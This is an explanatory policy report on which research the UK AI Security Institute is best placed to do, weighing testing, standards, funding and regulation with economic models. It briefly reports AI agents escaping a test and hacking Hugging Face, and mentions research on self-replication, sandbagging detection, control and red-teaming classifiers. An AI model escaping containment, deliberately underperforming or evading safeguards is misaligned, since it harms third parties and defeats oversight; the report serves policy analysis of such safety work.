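# What research a government AI safety institute is best placed to do

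## The UK institute and the choice of what to research

The AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and study how people might misuse them, how they might escape human control, and what would make them safer. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Similar bodies now exist in ten other countries, including France and Japan (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

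AI companies, universities and non-profits study the same risks as a state AI safety institute, so the institute has to decide which research to do itself. The UK institute has a little over a hundred technical staff to cover cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, crime, AI systems that act on their own, and AI's ability to sway what people believe. Only a government can do some of that work. A good university department could do other parts nearly as well, and some of it may not need publicly paid researchers at all.

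### The institute

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team that became the AI Safety Institute at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document, gave it three functions: carrying out evaluations, driving foundational research on AI safety, and exchanging information with other governments, companies, academics and the public. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well safeguards stop it from doing harm. "Foundational research" could mean developing better testing methods or inventing ways to make models safe, and much of the disagreement about the institute is over how broadly to interpret the phrase.

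The institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government policy. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has a role in both departments and attends Cabinet. The institute is now closer to the prime minister, and further from the officials responsible for university research, than it was for its first two and a half years.

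DSIT (2026) published its last annual accounts a week before the break-up. They include £240 million for the institute, as part of a four-year research settlement starting in 2026–27. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million a year that the AI Security Institute reported in mid-2026, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same things. The same settlement includes £1.2 billion for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state funder of high-risk research, and an expected £38.6 billion for UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities and can give more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. According to DSIT, the institute's staff had tested more than 30 advanced models.

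The institute has new leadership. Henry de Zoete, a government technology adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. He had previously set research strategy as deputy director of the institute's research unit, according to his official biography, the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. The institute's website, which carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), now gives both men the title of director. Jade Leung moved from chief technology officer to vice-chair at the end of September, as announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*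 (2026). In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist and Chris Summerfield was research director. Between them they had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

The institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. It depends on voluntary agreements for pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before its public release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change this. Companies' goodwill can fail for reasons unrelated to the institute's work, as it did for 17 days in the autumn of 2026.

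In July 2026 several of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Later that month Narayan (2026) told the chair of another committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) says the amendments Narayan announced to a pending cyber security bill deal with reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents.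 That falls well short of requiring companies to hand over models before release, so for now any research that needs unreleased models needs the consent of the firms that make them.

### Who else does this research

AI companies have the most resources for this research: access to their models' inner workings, training records, vast computing power, and data on how customers use the models. But they are not independent, because they are judging products they want to sell, and they normally cannot examine a rival's unreleased models.

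Universities have specialists in nearly every relevant subject, from virology to criminology, and some of them can spend years on one question. But most lack early access to models, as much computing power as companies have, and security clearance.

Third-party evaluators test models but are neither developers nor state bodies. Some are non-profits, such as METR in the United States, and others are firms, such as Apollo Research in Britain. They have specialist skills and can move fast, but they lack official standing and routine access to classified information. Like the institute, they depend on developers for access to models.

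The National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, both government partners of the AI Security Institute, know a great deal about real attackers and real weapons, but frontier AI is only one of their many concerns. Foreign counterparts have the same public status as the British institute but are generally smaller. In *Our Research Agenda*, the institute describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security.

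Cavanaugh and Camilleri treat "growing competition from other public bodies and US nonprofits" as a threat to the institute's relevance. They may be right about the institute, but for the public this competition is closer to good news, because the institute's staff can stop doing work that others do well.

### Testing, measurement research and mitigation research

The institute uses the word "research" for almost everything its technical staff do, which hides some differences that matter for deciding who should do which work.

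Testing means running evaluations on particular models and reporting the results. One of the AI Security Institute's tests measures how readily models help with crime. Its staff worked with other parts of government to write requests for technical help. Some were openly criminal, such as how to embezzle from a company without tripping its internal controls, and others could have an innocent purpose. The staff reworded and repeated these requests to make a large dataset, put it to a range of models, and had another language model grade each answer as a substantial response, an unsubstantial one or a refusal. A high share of substantial responses suggests that the developer's refusal training is weak. The institute acknowledges that the test covers only text, gives the model a single request with no follow-up, and measures whether a model complies but not how much its answer would help a criminal.

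Testing can also track a whole field. The AI Security Institute compared the cyber skills of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with those of closed models. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Ministers can use this gap as a rough estimate of how long a dangerous skill is available only in models that companies control.

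Measurement research is work on how to test well. It covers study design, statistics and elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. The institute had built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, quick enough to run before a model's release, when its staff concluded that such tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do. A skilled attacker would keep trying after one standard prompt failed. The staff therefore developed what they call expert probing, in which a team of cyber and AI specialists works with a model in an open-ended way to see how far it can get. The team also looks for the least human help an AI agent needs to finish a task. Anyone who learns this method can apply it to the next model.

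Mitigation research aims to make models safer. It includes work on safeguards, the technical measures that stop people from using a model for harm; alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend; and control, which means keeping a system in check even if its alignment is imperfect. A modest example from the institute's agenda is a collection of cyber questions sorted by whether answering them does harm on balance. Developers can use it to decide what their models should refuse. The sorting is difficult because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

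Testing, measurement research and mitigation research overlap. The institute built a set of 50 tasks to find out whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. Designing those tasks was measurement research, while running them on a new model is testing. The results of the crime test go back to developers, who can use them to repair their refusal training, so a test can also contribute to mitigation. But the three have different requirements. Testing a model before release requires early access and quick results. Much measurement research can use models already on the market. Mitigation research can require retraining a model or inspecting its internals, which developers have far more freedom to do than anyone else.

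### Comparative advantage

Economists since David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century have used comparative advantage to decide who should do which task. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of its other useful work by doing that task than anyone else would. That party may not be the one that does the task best. In its agenda, the institute gives weight to solutions "best delivered by a government backed research organisation", which is close to the more intuitive rule of giving each task to whoever does it best.

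An invented example shows the difference. Suppose there are two jobs to do. One is an evaluation that uses secret material, such as intelligence about how a hostile group works. The other is a public benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can score a model. The institute and a university could each do either, at these costs in researcher-months (one researcher working for one month):

| | One secret evaluation | One public benchmark | Benchmarks given up for each secret evaluation |
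|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| University | 50 | 6 | 8.3 |

The institute should do the secret evaluations and leave benchmarks to the university, even though the institute is faster at both. If each job went to whoever does it best, the university would have nothing to do. The last column shows how many benchmarks each could build in the time it needs for one secret evaluation. The institute needs 10 months, in which it could build 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 benchmarks. The university would need 50 months, because it would first have to get its staff cleared and find a secure building, and could build 50 ÷ 6 ≈ 8.3 benchmarks in that time.

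If the university drops one secret evaluation, it can use the time to build 8.3 more benchmarks. The institute can take on that evaluation by building 2.5 fewer benchmarks. Together they complete the same number of secret evaluations and build 5.8 more benchmarks.

The answer depends especially on how long the university would take to do the secret evaluation, which the example puts at 50 months. If it took 15 months, the university would give up 2.5 benchmarks, the same as the institute, and neither would have a comparative advantage. At 14 months the university would have the comparative advantage in secret work, although the institute would still be faster at it. Most of the 50 months come from barriers of clearance and access, some of which the government controls. The argument that only the institute can do a piece of research is therefore weaker when ministers could easily give someone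 else access.

The example also leaves out things that matter a great deal in practice, starting with conflicts of interest. If it included an AI company that could run the secret evaluation on its own model in three months, the arithmetic might well favor giving that company the job. But the company would in effect be deciding whether its own product was fit to sell, and saving seven researcher-months would not make up for an answer that nobody could rely on.

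Even an honest tester has to be believed. If two organisations ran the same test and got the same score, a minister or a foreign government might still trust one result much more than the other. Trust matters most when the work is secret, because outsiders cannot rerun it. A state institute is somewhat easier to trust than a company, but the British government also wants to attract AI investment, and its institute has close partnerships with the developers it tests.

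The arithmetic also assumes that the university will build the benchmarks assigned to it, but it may prefer other work. Academics tend to advance their careers more by publishing new findings than by maintaining a test that other people use, and a company has little reason to pay for a benchmark that makes its competitors look good. The university's advantage in building benchmarks is useful only if it builds them. If nobody takes the job on, the institute can build the benchmark itself and give up 0.4 of a secret evaluation, or it can pay the university for six researcher-months and give up only the staff time needed to choose and supervise the grant.

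## The case for a state research programme

When the UK government founded the institute, it planned for the institute to do research that universities and companies cannot do or are not doing. A grant can persuade a university to take on neglected work, but it helps much less if the work needs secret intelligence or an unreleased model, because the university still won't have access to them. A good case for a state research programme therefore has to show both that the work matters and that paying somebody else to do it would work less well.

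### The institute's own criteria

The AI Security Institute's research agenda favours work on risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse, and solutions that a government-backed research body is best placed to deliver.

Severity helps the institute choose a problem but doesn't settle who should work on it, because an engineered pandemic would be just as bad whoever did the research. Only the phrase about government backing concerns who should do the work, and the institute applies it to solutions rather than to research on how dangerous AI is. Some of the institute's own plans would be hard to justify by the need for government backing. For example, a university psychology department could run the planned study of whether people who take advice from AI models on health, relationships or careers end up better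 or worse off.

The institute also names three ways it expects its research to make a difference. One is "state awareness", which means giving findings to policymakers, above all in the British and American governments and their national security agencies. For example, the institute's crime researchers work with the Home Office and the police on scenarios of how criminals might use AI, and plan to share results that would help the police allocate resources. A university could publish similar scenarios, but the police would be less willing to tell it what they already know about criminals.

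"International protocols" means turning findings into standards and good practice, and getting developers and other governments to follow them. For instance, the institute has written principles for testing safeguards, and it reports that developers' safety teams adopt such principles. A government is useful here mainly because other governments and large companies will come to meetings it calls.

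The institute also wants to be an "independent technical partner" to AI companies. It tests their models, tells them about dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and suggests fixes. For example, it tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, by trying to get past them. The public benefits from this work because the free expert testing helps the company improve its filters.

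Much of this concerns how governments use research, which others could carry out. Officials could learn about AI risks from a university's results, and diplomats could negotiate a standard that a non-profit had drafted. In 2023, the UK government argued for a state role in research on the grounds that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and that nobody outside, including governments, could verify the results. A government that wants to rely on such results needs people who can check them, but it is less clear how much research those people must do themselves.

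### Why companies underinvest in shared knowledge

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons why a market economy spends too little on useful research.

Research is risky, and a firm cannot fully insure against failure. Insurance that paid out whenever a project failed would weaken the firm's incentive to succeed, just as fire insurance weakens the incentive to prevent fires. A large corporation with many small projects can insure itself, but only imperfectly.

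A firm also has trouble profiting from what it learns. Buyers can't judge information until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Anyone who does buy it can copy it cheaply, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Patents help only partly. If a firm's tests show that a metal resists heat, a rival may examine related metals, and no patent system could make the rival pay for the hint.

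Finally, a thousand people can use a finding at little more cost than one. Society does best if the finding is free, but a firm that gives it away earns nothing, and a firm that charges for it keeps some users out. Arrow expected firms to underinvest most in basic research, because its results are useful only as inputs to other research. Those results can also be useful in fields where the firm does no business. *Basic Research Spillovers, Innovation Policy and Growth*, a later model of private firms alongside a public research sector, starts from the economist Richard Nelson's 1959 remark that successful basic research often has "practical value in many fields".

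Safety research fits this account well. Suppose a method for catching models that deliberately underperform in tests would cost £3 million to develop and be worth £1 million to each of five AI companies. Together they would gain £5 million, but no single company would pay £3 million for a benefit of £1 million. They could share the cost, although the UK government notes that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what firms can tell each other. The £5 million also excludes benefits to everyone who isn't a developer. If better tests prevent a cyber attack on a hospital, most of the benefit goes to patients who have never paid an AI company.

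Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body that doesn't answer to profit and loss, should finance research. The case for a state institute must also show that the government should do research itself, because public money can go to universities, which already did much of the basic research in 1962. Arrow also thought a government would find it difficult to decide how much to spend and to keep the work efficient. He cited a colleague, Charles Hitch, who believed that governments were biased against risky inventions and centralised research too much. If Hitch was right, a state institute could neglect risky research, which is one of the market failings it is meant to correct.

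Nelson's 1959 article came closer to an argument for state laboratories. Looking back on it in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) recalled concluding that government should pay most of the cost of basic research, and that universities and public laboratories, rather than companies, should do it because they were much more used to making their findings public.

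This argument supports the AI Security Institute's open work, such as Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. It doesn't support the institute's secret work, because other researchers can't build on research they can't read. The institute leaves the details of its work on dangerous science out of its agenda and withholds some of its methods and aims because they are sensitive. That secrecy may be wise, but the work needs a separate justification.

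By 2006 Nelson had also come to think that the "market failure" approach was lopsided, because showing that companies do something badly does not show that another institution does it well. He had trusted universities too much. In 1959 he assumed that nobody could patent basic scientific findings, but American universities later patented many. He describes how Johns Hopkins patented an antibody that picks out stem cells and gave one company an exclusive licence. Another company was first to develop a working process for isolating the cells, but it lost a lawsuit over the patent and in effect closed down. A government that pays universities for safety research can guard against this by making open publication a condition of the grant, which is much cheaper than building a laboratory.

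### Who should choose the work

The economic arguments so far support public funding but offer much less guidance on who should employ the scientists. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) addresses that question with a model in which university scientists choose their own projects and methods, while a firm's owner can tell scientists what to do but has to pay them more because they value their freedom. The paper cites evidence from biologists with new PhDs who had several job offers at once. Jobs with more scientific freedom paid them less, by roughly 20–30% of salary.

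The model follows a line of research, such as the development of a drug, through several stages. The line pays off only if every stage succeeds. At each stage a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which may complete the stage, or an alternative strategy, which can't complete it but which the scientist may find more interesting. The symbols are:

- *V*: the value of the finished product
- *p*: the chance that a scientist following the practical strategy completes the stage
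- *α*: the chance that the scientist turns out to prefer the practical strategy
- *R*: the wage that the scientist could earn in another profession
- *z*: what it costs the scientist, in money terms, to follow the strategy they like less

A university pays *R*, because its scientists always do what they prefer. A firm insists on the practical strategy. There is a chance of 1 − *α* that the scientist will dislike it, so the firm has to pay *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*. At the last stage, with one scientist at work, the expected gains are:

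Firm: *pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*

University: *αpV* − *R*

The difference between them is (1 − *α*)(*pV* − *z*), so the firm does better when

*pV* > *z*

Directing scientists is worthwhile when the expected payoff from practical work is greater than the cost to them of losing their freedom. At an earlier stage *i*, the condition is *p*Π<sub>*i*+1</sub> > *z*, where Π<sub>*i*+1</sub> replaces *V* and is the value of reaching the next stage, after allowing for all the wages and risks still to come. This value is smaller the further the work is from a product, so in the model universities should do the early stages and firms the late ones.

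Suppose a line has three stages and a product worth $2.8 million, with *p* = 0.5, *α* = 0.6, *R* = $100,000 and *z* = $250,000. The university pays $100,000 and the firm pays $100,000 + 0.4 × $250,000 = $200,000. The calculation, in thousands of dollars, starts with the last stage and works backwards, because the value of finishing one stage is the expected gain from the next.

| Stage | Value of success | Expected payoff from practical work | Firm's gain | University's gain |
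|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,800 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 740 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 600 | 400 | 260 |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 0 | 20 |

Practical work is worth more than *z* at stages 2 and 3, so the firm does better there. At stage 1 it is worth only $200,000, less than *z*. The firm would just break even, while the university would come out $20,000 ahead because its scientist costs less.

Aghion and colleagues give a longer example, with eight stages and no limit on how many scientists an employer can hire. The best plan keeps the first three stages in universities and gives the whole line a 7.8% chance of success. If firms instead take over as soon as the idea is worth anything to them, which is after the first stage, they hire fewer scientists because each one costs more, and the chance of success falls to 4.4%.

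In another version of the model, scientists who pursue the alternative strategy can open up entirely new lines of research. If *B* is the expected value of those lines, the firm does better than a university only when *p*Π<sub>*i*+1</sub> > *z* + *B*. Firms ignore *B* because the new lines are too far from a product to be worth developing at a firm's wages, which strengthens the case for leaving the early work in universities.

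Aghion and colleagues do not include a state laboratory in their model, so this report adds one. The laboratory directs its scientists and pays them the same wage as a firm would, but it has nothing to sell and counts the benefit to the public, *S*, in place of the revenue, *V*. The government could instead give a grant to a university, whose scientists choose what to work on. By the same algebra, the state laboratory does better than the grant when *pS* > *z*. A firm won't do the work if *pV* is less than the wage it would have to pay. The state laboratory is therefore best suited to work that has a large, near-term public benefit but would make little money.

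Testing a model before its release is work of this kind. Suppose ministers need to know whether a new model would help someone attack the power grid, and a good answer is worth $2 million to the public but only $100,000 to a company. With the same wages and odds as before, a company would spend $200,000 to gain an expected $50,000. A university grant would produce a net public benefit of 0.6 × $1 million − $100,000 = $500,000. The state laboratory would produce more, $1 million − $200,000 = $800,000, because its scientists, unlike the university's, can't choose to work on something else.

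The extension is less helpful for research with a distant payoff. If success at the first stage is worth only $400,000 to the public, the university grant is the better choice, for the same reason that the university did better than the firm in the table. But the benefit of preventing a catastrophe could be so large that *pS* exceeds *z* at every stage, and the formula would then favour directing all the research from the start. That is hard to believe, because it assumes that the director knows which work is practical. With stakes that high, *z* hardly matters, and the choice depends on whether directed work or free exploration is more likely to produce something that prevents the catastrophe. A director can judge this fairly well for a test due in three weeks, but probably no one can for the alignment of systems that nobody has built yet, which is a reason to leave researchers free.

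A state institute could also leave its researchers free to choose their own work. It would have to promise not to redirect them when priorities changed, and ministers can break that promise more easily than a university can revoke tenure.

### Sorting evaluations between developers

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin School, offers a more practical way of dividing the work. It covers only the development of evaluations, which is one part of safety research, and compares four ways to organise it.

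A state institute can develop an evaluation itself. This keeps information secure, lets the institute use classified material and avoids dependence on AI companies, but it is expensive and does not help other evaluators grow. The institute can also hire outside experts to work alongside its staff, which adds specialist skill but requires more coordination. A third party can develop the evaluation alone with a grant from the state, a foundation or an AI company. This leaves room for experiments and lets several groups check each other's work, but the state has less control over quality. Finally, an AI company can develop the evaluation. It has plenty of expertise and can do the work at low cost, but it has an obvious interest in a test that its own model will pass.

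Thurnherr and colleagues list eight criteria for choosing between these arrangements, though they say there are nine. Four concern the risk: how specialised the necessary knowledge is, how sensitive the information is, how urgent the evaluation is, and whether the developer has good reason to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily an outsider could check that the evaluation works. When they apply the criteria to examples, they also consider how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the method is, though neither is listed separately.

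They apply the criteria in two steps. They first ask who is *capable* of developing the evaluation, which rules out anyone without the necessary knowledge, clearance, access or money. Then they ask which of the remaining candidates is most *suitable*. A suitable developer is quick, efficient, and independent enough given the seriousness of the risk. If its interests differ from the public's, a public body should at least be able to find out quickly if the evaluation doesn't work.

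Neither step asks what other work the developer would have to give up, so the procedure is not a full test of comparative advantage.

Thurnherr and colleagues work through three cases:

| Evaluation | What it requires | Who should develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon? Testers attack it with extensive access to its inner workings. | Rare skills, possibly classified information, extensive model access | State institutes and related public bodies |
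| Can a model help someone make a biological weapon using unclassified information? An uplift study compares people with and without the model. | Rare biological expertise, but no classified information or special model access | Third parties with public funding; perhaps AI companies too, by legal requirement |
| Can a model help with cyber attacks? Testers attack it from outside, as an ordinary user could. | Security expertise, which exists inside and outside government; mostly unclassified information | Third parties with public funding; perhaps AI companies too, by legal requirement |

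Only one of the three goes to the state, even though all three risks are severe. When a risk is severe, the government has reason to make sure that good evaluations exist. It should develop them itself only if there is a further reason, such as a need for secrecy or deep access to a model. By this reasoning, the UK institute could have left a fair number of its 80-odd automated cyber evaluations to groups it funded.

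Uplift studies are an awkward case for supporters of a state programme, who often cite large human trials as work only a government can do. Thurnherr and colleagues would give these studies to outsiders because they assume the studies would be relatively cheap to develop, with no long technical process involved. That seems right for designing a study but doubtful for running one, since a trial may need hundreds of volunteers, a laboratory and weeks of supervision. The state could therefore still have an advantage in running large trials, but that advantage can't come from secrecy when the information is public.

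Thurnherr and colleagues also warn against exaggerating how often evaluations need a security clearance. Many biological evaluations can test whether a model gives good advice on laboratory methods or on fixing a failed experiment, and none of that is secret. The group included a member of the UK institute's staff and an adviser at Apollo Research, one of the third parties that might receive the funding, so the memo isn't simply an outsider's complaint about government.

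### Four testable claims

Supporters of a state programme can point to four advantages over universities, companies and non-profits. Each is a factual claim that evidence could weaken.

A state institute can run large trials with human participants that others can't or won't run. The AI Security Institute plans experiments in which people with little expertise attempt cyber attacks or criminal tasks, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The claim that a state institute is needed for such trials would be doubtful if other organisations had run equally large and realistic ones at a similar cost. It would also be weaker if the institute mostly paid contractors to run its trials, because the institute might then be good at funding trials but not necessarily at running them.

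The UK government claimed in 2023 that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these need very sensitive knowledge. One could test this by comparing an evaluation that uses classified knowledge with one built from published sources. If both gave the same results on the same models, the government's advantage would be small. It would also be small if outside experts with security clearances could run the evaluations.

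A state institute can compare models from rival companies by running the same test on all of them before release, and it can pass on lessons that the companies couldn't share among themselves. This is an advantage only if the companies give the institute access that they refuse to others and the institute is free to tell somebody what it finds. A non-profit with the same access and fewer restrictions on publishing would do this better.

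The remaining claim is that a state institute can pursue long research agendas without commercial pressure. It clearly faces none, since it has no product to sell, but political pressure could do the same damage. The claim would be supported if the institute kept difficult lines of research going for years, through changes of minister and government priorities, and got further with them than a university would with the same money.

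## The case for testing, setting standards or funding others

Someone could accept that a state institute has all four advantages and still want it to do very little research. A researcher at the UK institute who spends a year on alignment can't spend that year testing models or judging grant applications. Some critics of a broad research programme would have the institute's staff check models before release, while others would have them write standards so that private firms can do the checking. Still others would have the institute pay universities and non-profits for research, and keep only enough scientists to supervise them.

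### Testing, with a regulator to act on the results

The first argument for testing is that a government institute can get access to unreleased models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. A university team without access could not have done this, however talented. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, told the newspaper that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework."

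The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, has argued since 2024 that such tests do little good unless somebody can act on the results. Its *Safety first?* (2024) compares the British arrangement to a drug trial in which the manufacturer sets the standards and the regulator has no power to refuse approval. It argues that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to let the AI Safety Institute and other regulators demand access to models, training data and documentation, and block the release of anything too dangerous.

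When the essay appeared, three of the four major developers had failed to give the institute the early access it requested. When a company cooperated, testers could usually only send prompts to the model and read the replies, without seeing the training data. A company could also let the institute test one version of a model and then sell another, and small changes between versions can undo safety features.

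The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted different tests. Its essay urged the AI institute to work with the regulators of particular industries and test products in use, because a language model's safety depends partly on the product built around it and the people who use it. It suggested starting with AI tools that the government was trying out on its own staff. All this would be expensive. The essay put the running cost of an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year, well above the AI institute's whole budget, and suggested that a levy on industry might be needed.

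Two months later the Ada Lovelace Institute published a longer study, *Under the radar?* (2024), that makes the case for testing look weaker. Researchers interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society, and concluded that evaluations alone cannot establish that a model is safe. Developers can train a model on the test questions or choose tests it does well on, and laboratory results may not predict how the model behaves in ordinary use. The study recommended combining evaluations with codes of practice, incident reports and monitoring after release.

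The study also ranked three uses of evaluations by how workable they were at the time. Gathering evidence for policy came first, and helping a regulator investigate a particular model or company came second. Deciding whether a model may go on sale came last, although that is the use that would require approval powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that the powers would improve the tests, because companies would take evaluations more seriously if a regulator could act on them. That is plausible, since drug regulators shaped the clinical trials they rely on. But somebody would still have to invent better tests, and the study asked funders to pay for basic research into how evaluations work. The May essay also called for independent research as a counterweight to industry's, so the best-known advocate of testing with legal force doesn't want an institute that only tests.

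Parliament has moved towards the Ada Lovelace Institute's view of regulation faster than ministers have. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* describes media reports of a planned bill that would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and put the AI institute at arm's length from ministers. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that by March 2025 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, was warning that the government might push the legislation aside to stay close to the Trump administration. When an MP asked that July whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

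Two parliamentary committees have since asked for more. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), arguing that many regulators each deal with some of the harms and nobody coordinates them. Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of power to demand access to a model or halt its deployment. The committee praised the AI institute's work but noted that it "is not a regulator". Under the voluntary system, nothing guarantees that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the institute's.

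These proposals differ on who should hold the powers. The campaign group ControlAI would turn the institute itself into the regulator. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the AI institute to have blocking powers, but by July 2026 it was calling for a dedicated regulator, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). A separate regulator seems better for research. Companies let the institute's staff look for weaknesses in unreleased models partly because those staff can't fine them, and would probably be less open with an inspector.

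An institute that focused mainly on testing would stop most of its mitigation research, including alignment work. It would also drop studies that don't help it judge a particular model, such as the one on how people fare after taking advice from AI. It would keep the measurement research it needed for its tests.

The best reply is that more testers would not fix either problem the Ada Lovelace Institute found. If the methods are weak, extra staff would only produce more unreliable results, and those results would still be only advice if no one can block a release. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the American AI safety institute, defended a mixed programme in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, describing a "virtuous cycle" in which research, testing and guidance inform one another. Whether testers need to do research themselves is a separate dispute.

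Specialising in early tests would also make the institute dependent on access that others can withdraw. It lost access for 17 days in the autumn of 2026. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, this was because the White House had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. A body that existed only to test unreleased American models would have been unable to do its main work during that time.

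### Setting standards for others to test against

Marc Warner, who runs the London company Faculty AI, doubted from the start that one institute could keep up with new models. In early 2024, his firm had a contract to help the institute test whether people could prompt models to bypass their safeguards. In an interview republished by Faculty AI, Warner praised the institute's speed but warned that it could end up "red teaming everything", or attacking every new model to find its weaknesses, and that a backlog would build up. He wanted it to set standards "for the wider world, rather than trying to do everything itself". Other governments and companies could then test to those standards, which he called a "much more scalable" way to keep AI safe. Soon afterwards, the institute acknowledged that it could not test every released model and said it would focus on the most advanced.

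Some invented numbers show when Warner would be right. Suppose the institute needs *t* researcher-months to test a model itself. Alternatively, it can spend *S* researcher-months a year writing a standard and keeping it up to date, and then *m* researcher-months checking each test that an outside firm carries out. With *n* models a year, testing costs the institute *tn* and the standard costs it *S* + *mn*, so the standard takes less of its time when

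*n* > *S* / (*t* − *m*)

If a test takes 6 months, the standard takes 60 and each check takes 2, the standard saves time once there are more than 15 models a year. But if the only way to find out whether an outside firm tested properly is to repeat most of its work, each check might take 5 months, and the standard would then save time only above 60 models a year. Warner's case therefore depends on quick checks as well as on the number of models. Checking is quick for a fixed set of questions with known answers, but much harder when the test depends on how inventively someone attacks the model.

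Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to support a British industry of *assurance* firms, which check and certify that AI systems work as they should. They suggest that Inspect, the institute's free evaluation software, could become the industry's standard tool. New firms would then save the cost of building their own, and British firms could hire staff who already knew it. The institute could also define what the government needs when it buys testing for critical services such as power and water, where the government may insist on domestic firms. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that checks the competence of testers and certifiers, would then certify the firms that qualify. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this goes beyond the institute's current mandate, which ministers would have to widen.

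Cavanaugh and Camilleri still want the institute to do research, through a few "big bets" on neglected subjects, developed with ARIA, the state funder of high-risk research. One is verification, which means finding ways for countries and companies to check that others are keeping to limits on AI development. tomsmilton argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that American regulation could restrain the race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but would do less internationally, so governments that wanted to slow AI development would need technical means of checking on one another. Another possible bet is software for identifying AI agents and tracing what they have done. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute suits this work because Britain is neither of the two AI superpowers and could act as an honest broker. This is a comparative advantage that an American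 company can't gain by hiring better engineers.

The institute would make room by doing fewer tests before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also say it should avoid becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its most critical asset and must not be overstretched. The institute already gives grants, so in practice their advice would mean keeping that programme small or passing it to another organisation.

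The economic promise of this plan is less certain than its proponents make it sound. They write that the British assurance industry, worth about £1 billion in 2024, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* gives a figure of £18.8 billion, but for 2035, and only if barriers to the use of AI come down. Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth* summarises another government report, which expected only £6.5 billion by 2035. Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) projected a global market of $276 billion by 2030 but said that most of the technologies still needed investment in research before they could work at scale. Much of the industry checks ordinary business software for fairness or privacy, which has little to do with whether a frontier model can help someone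 attack a power station.

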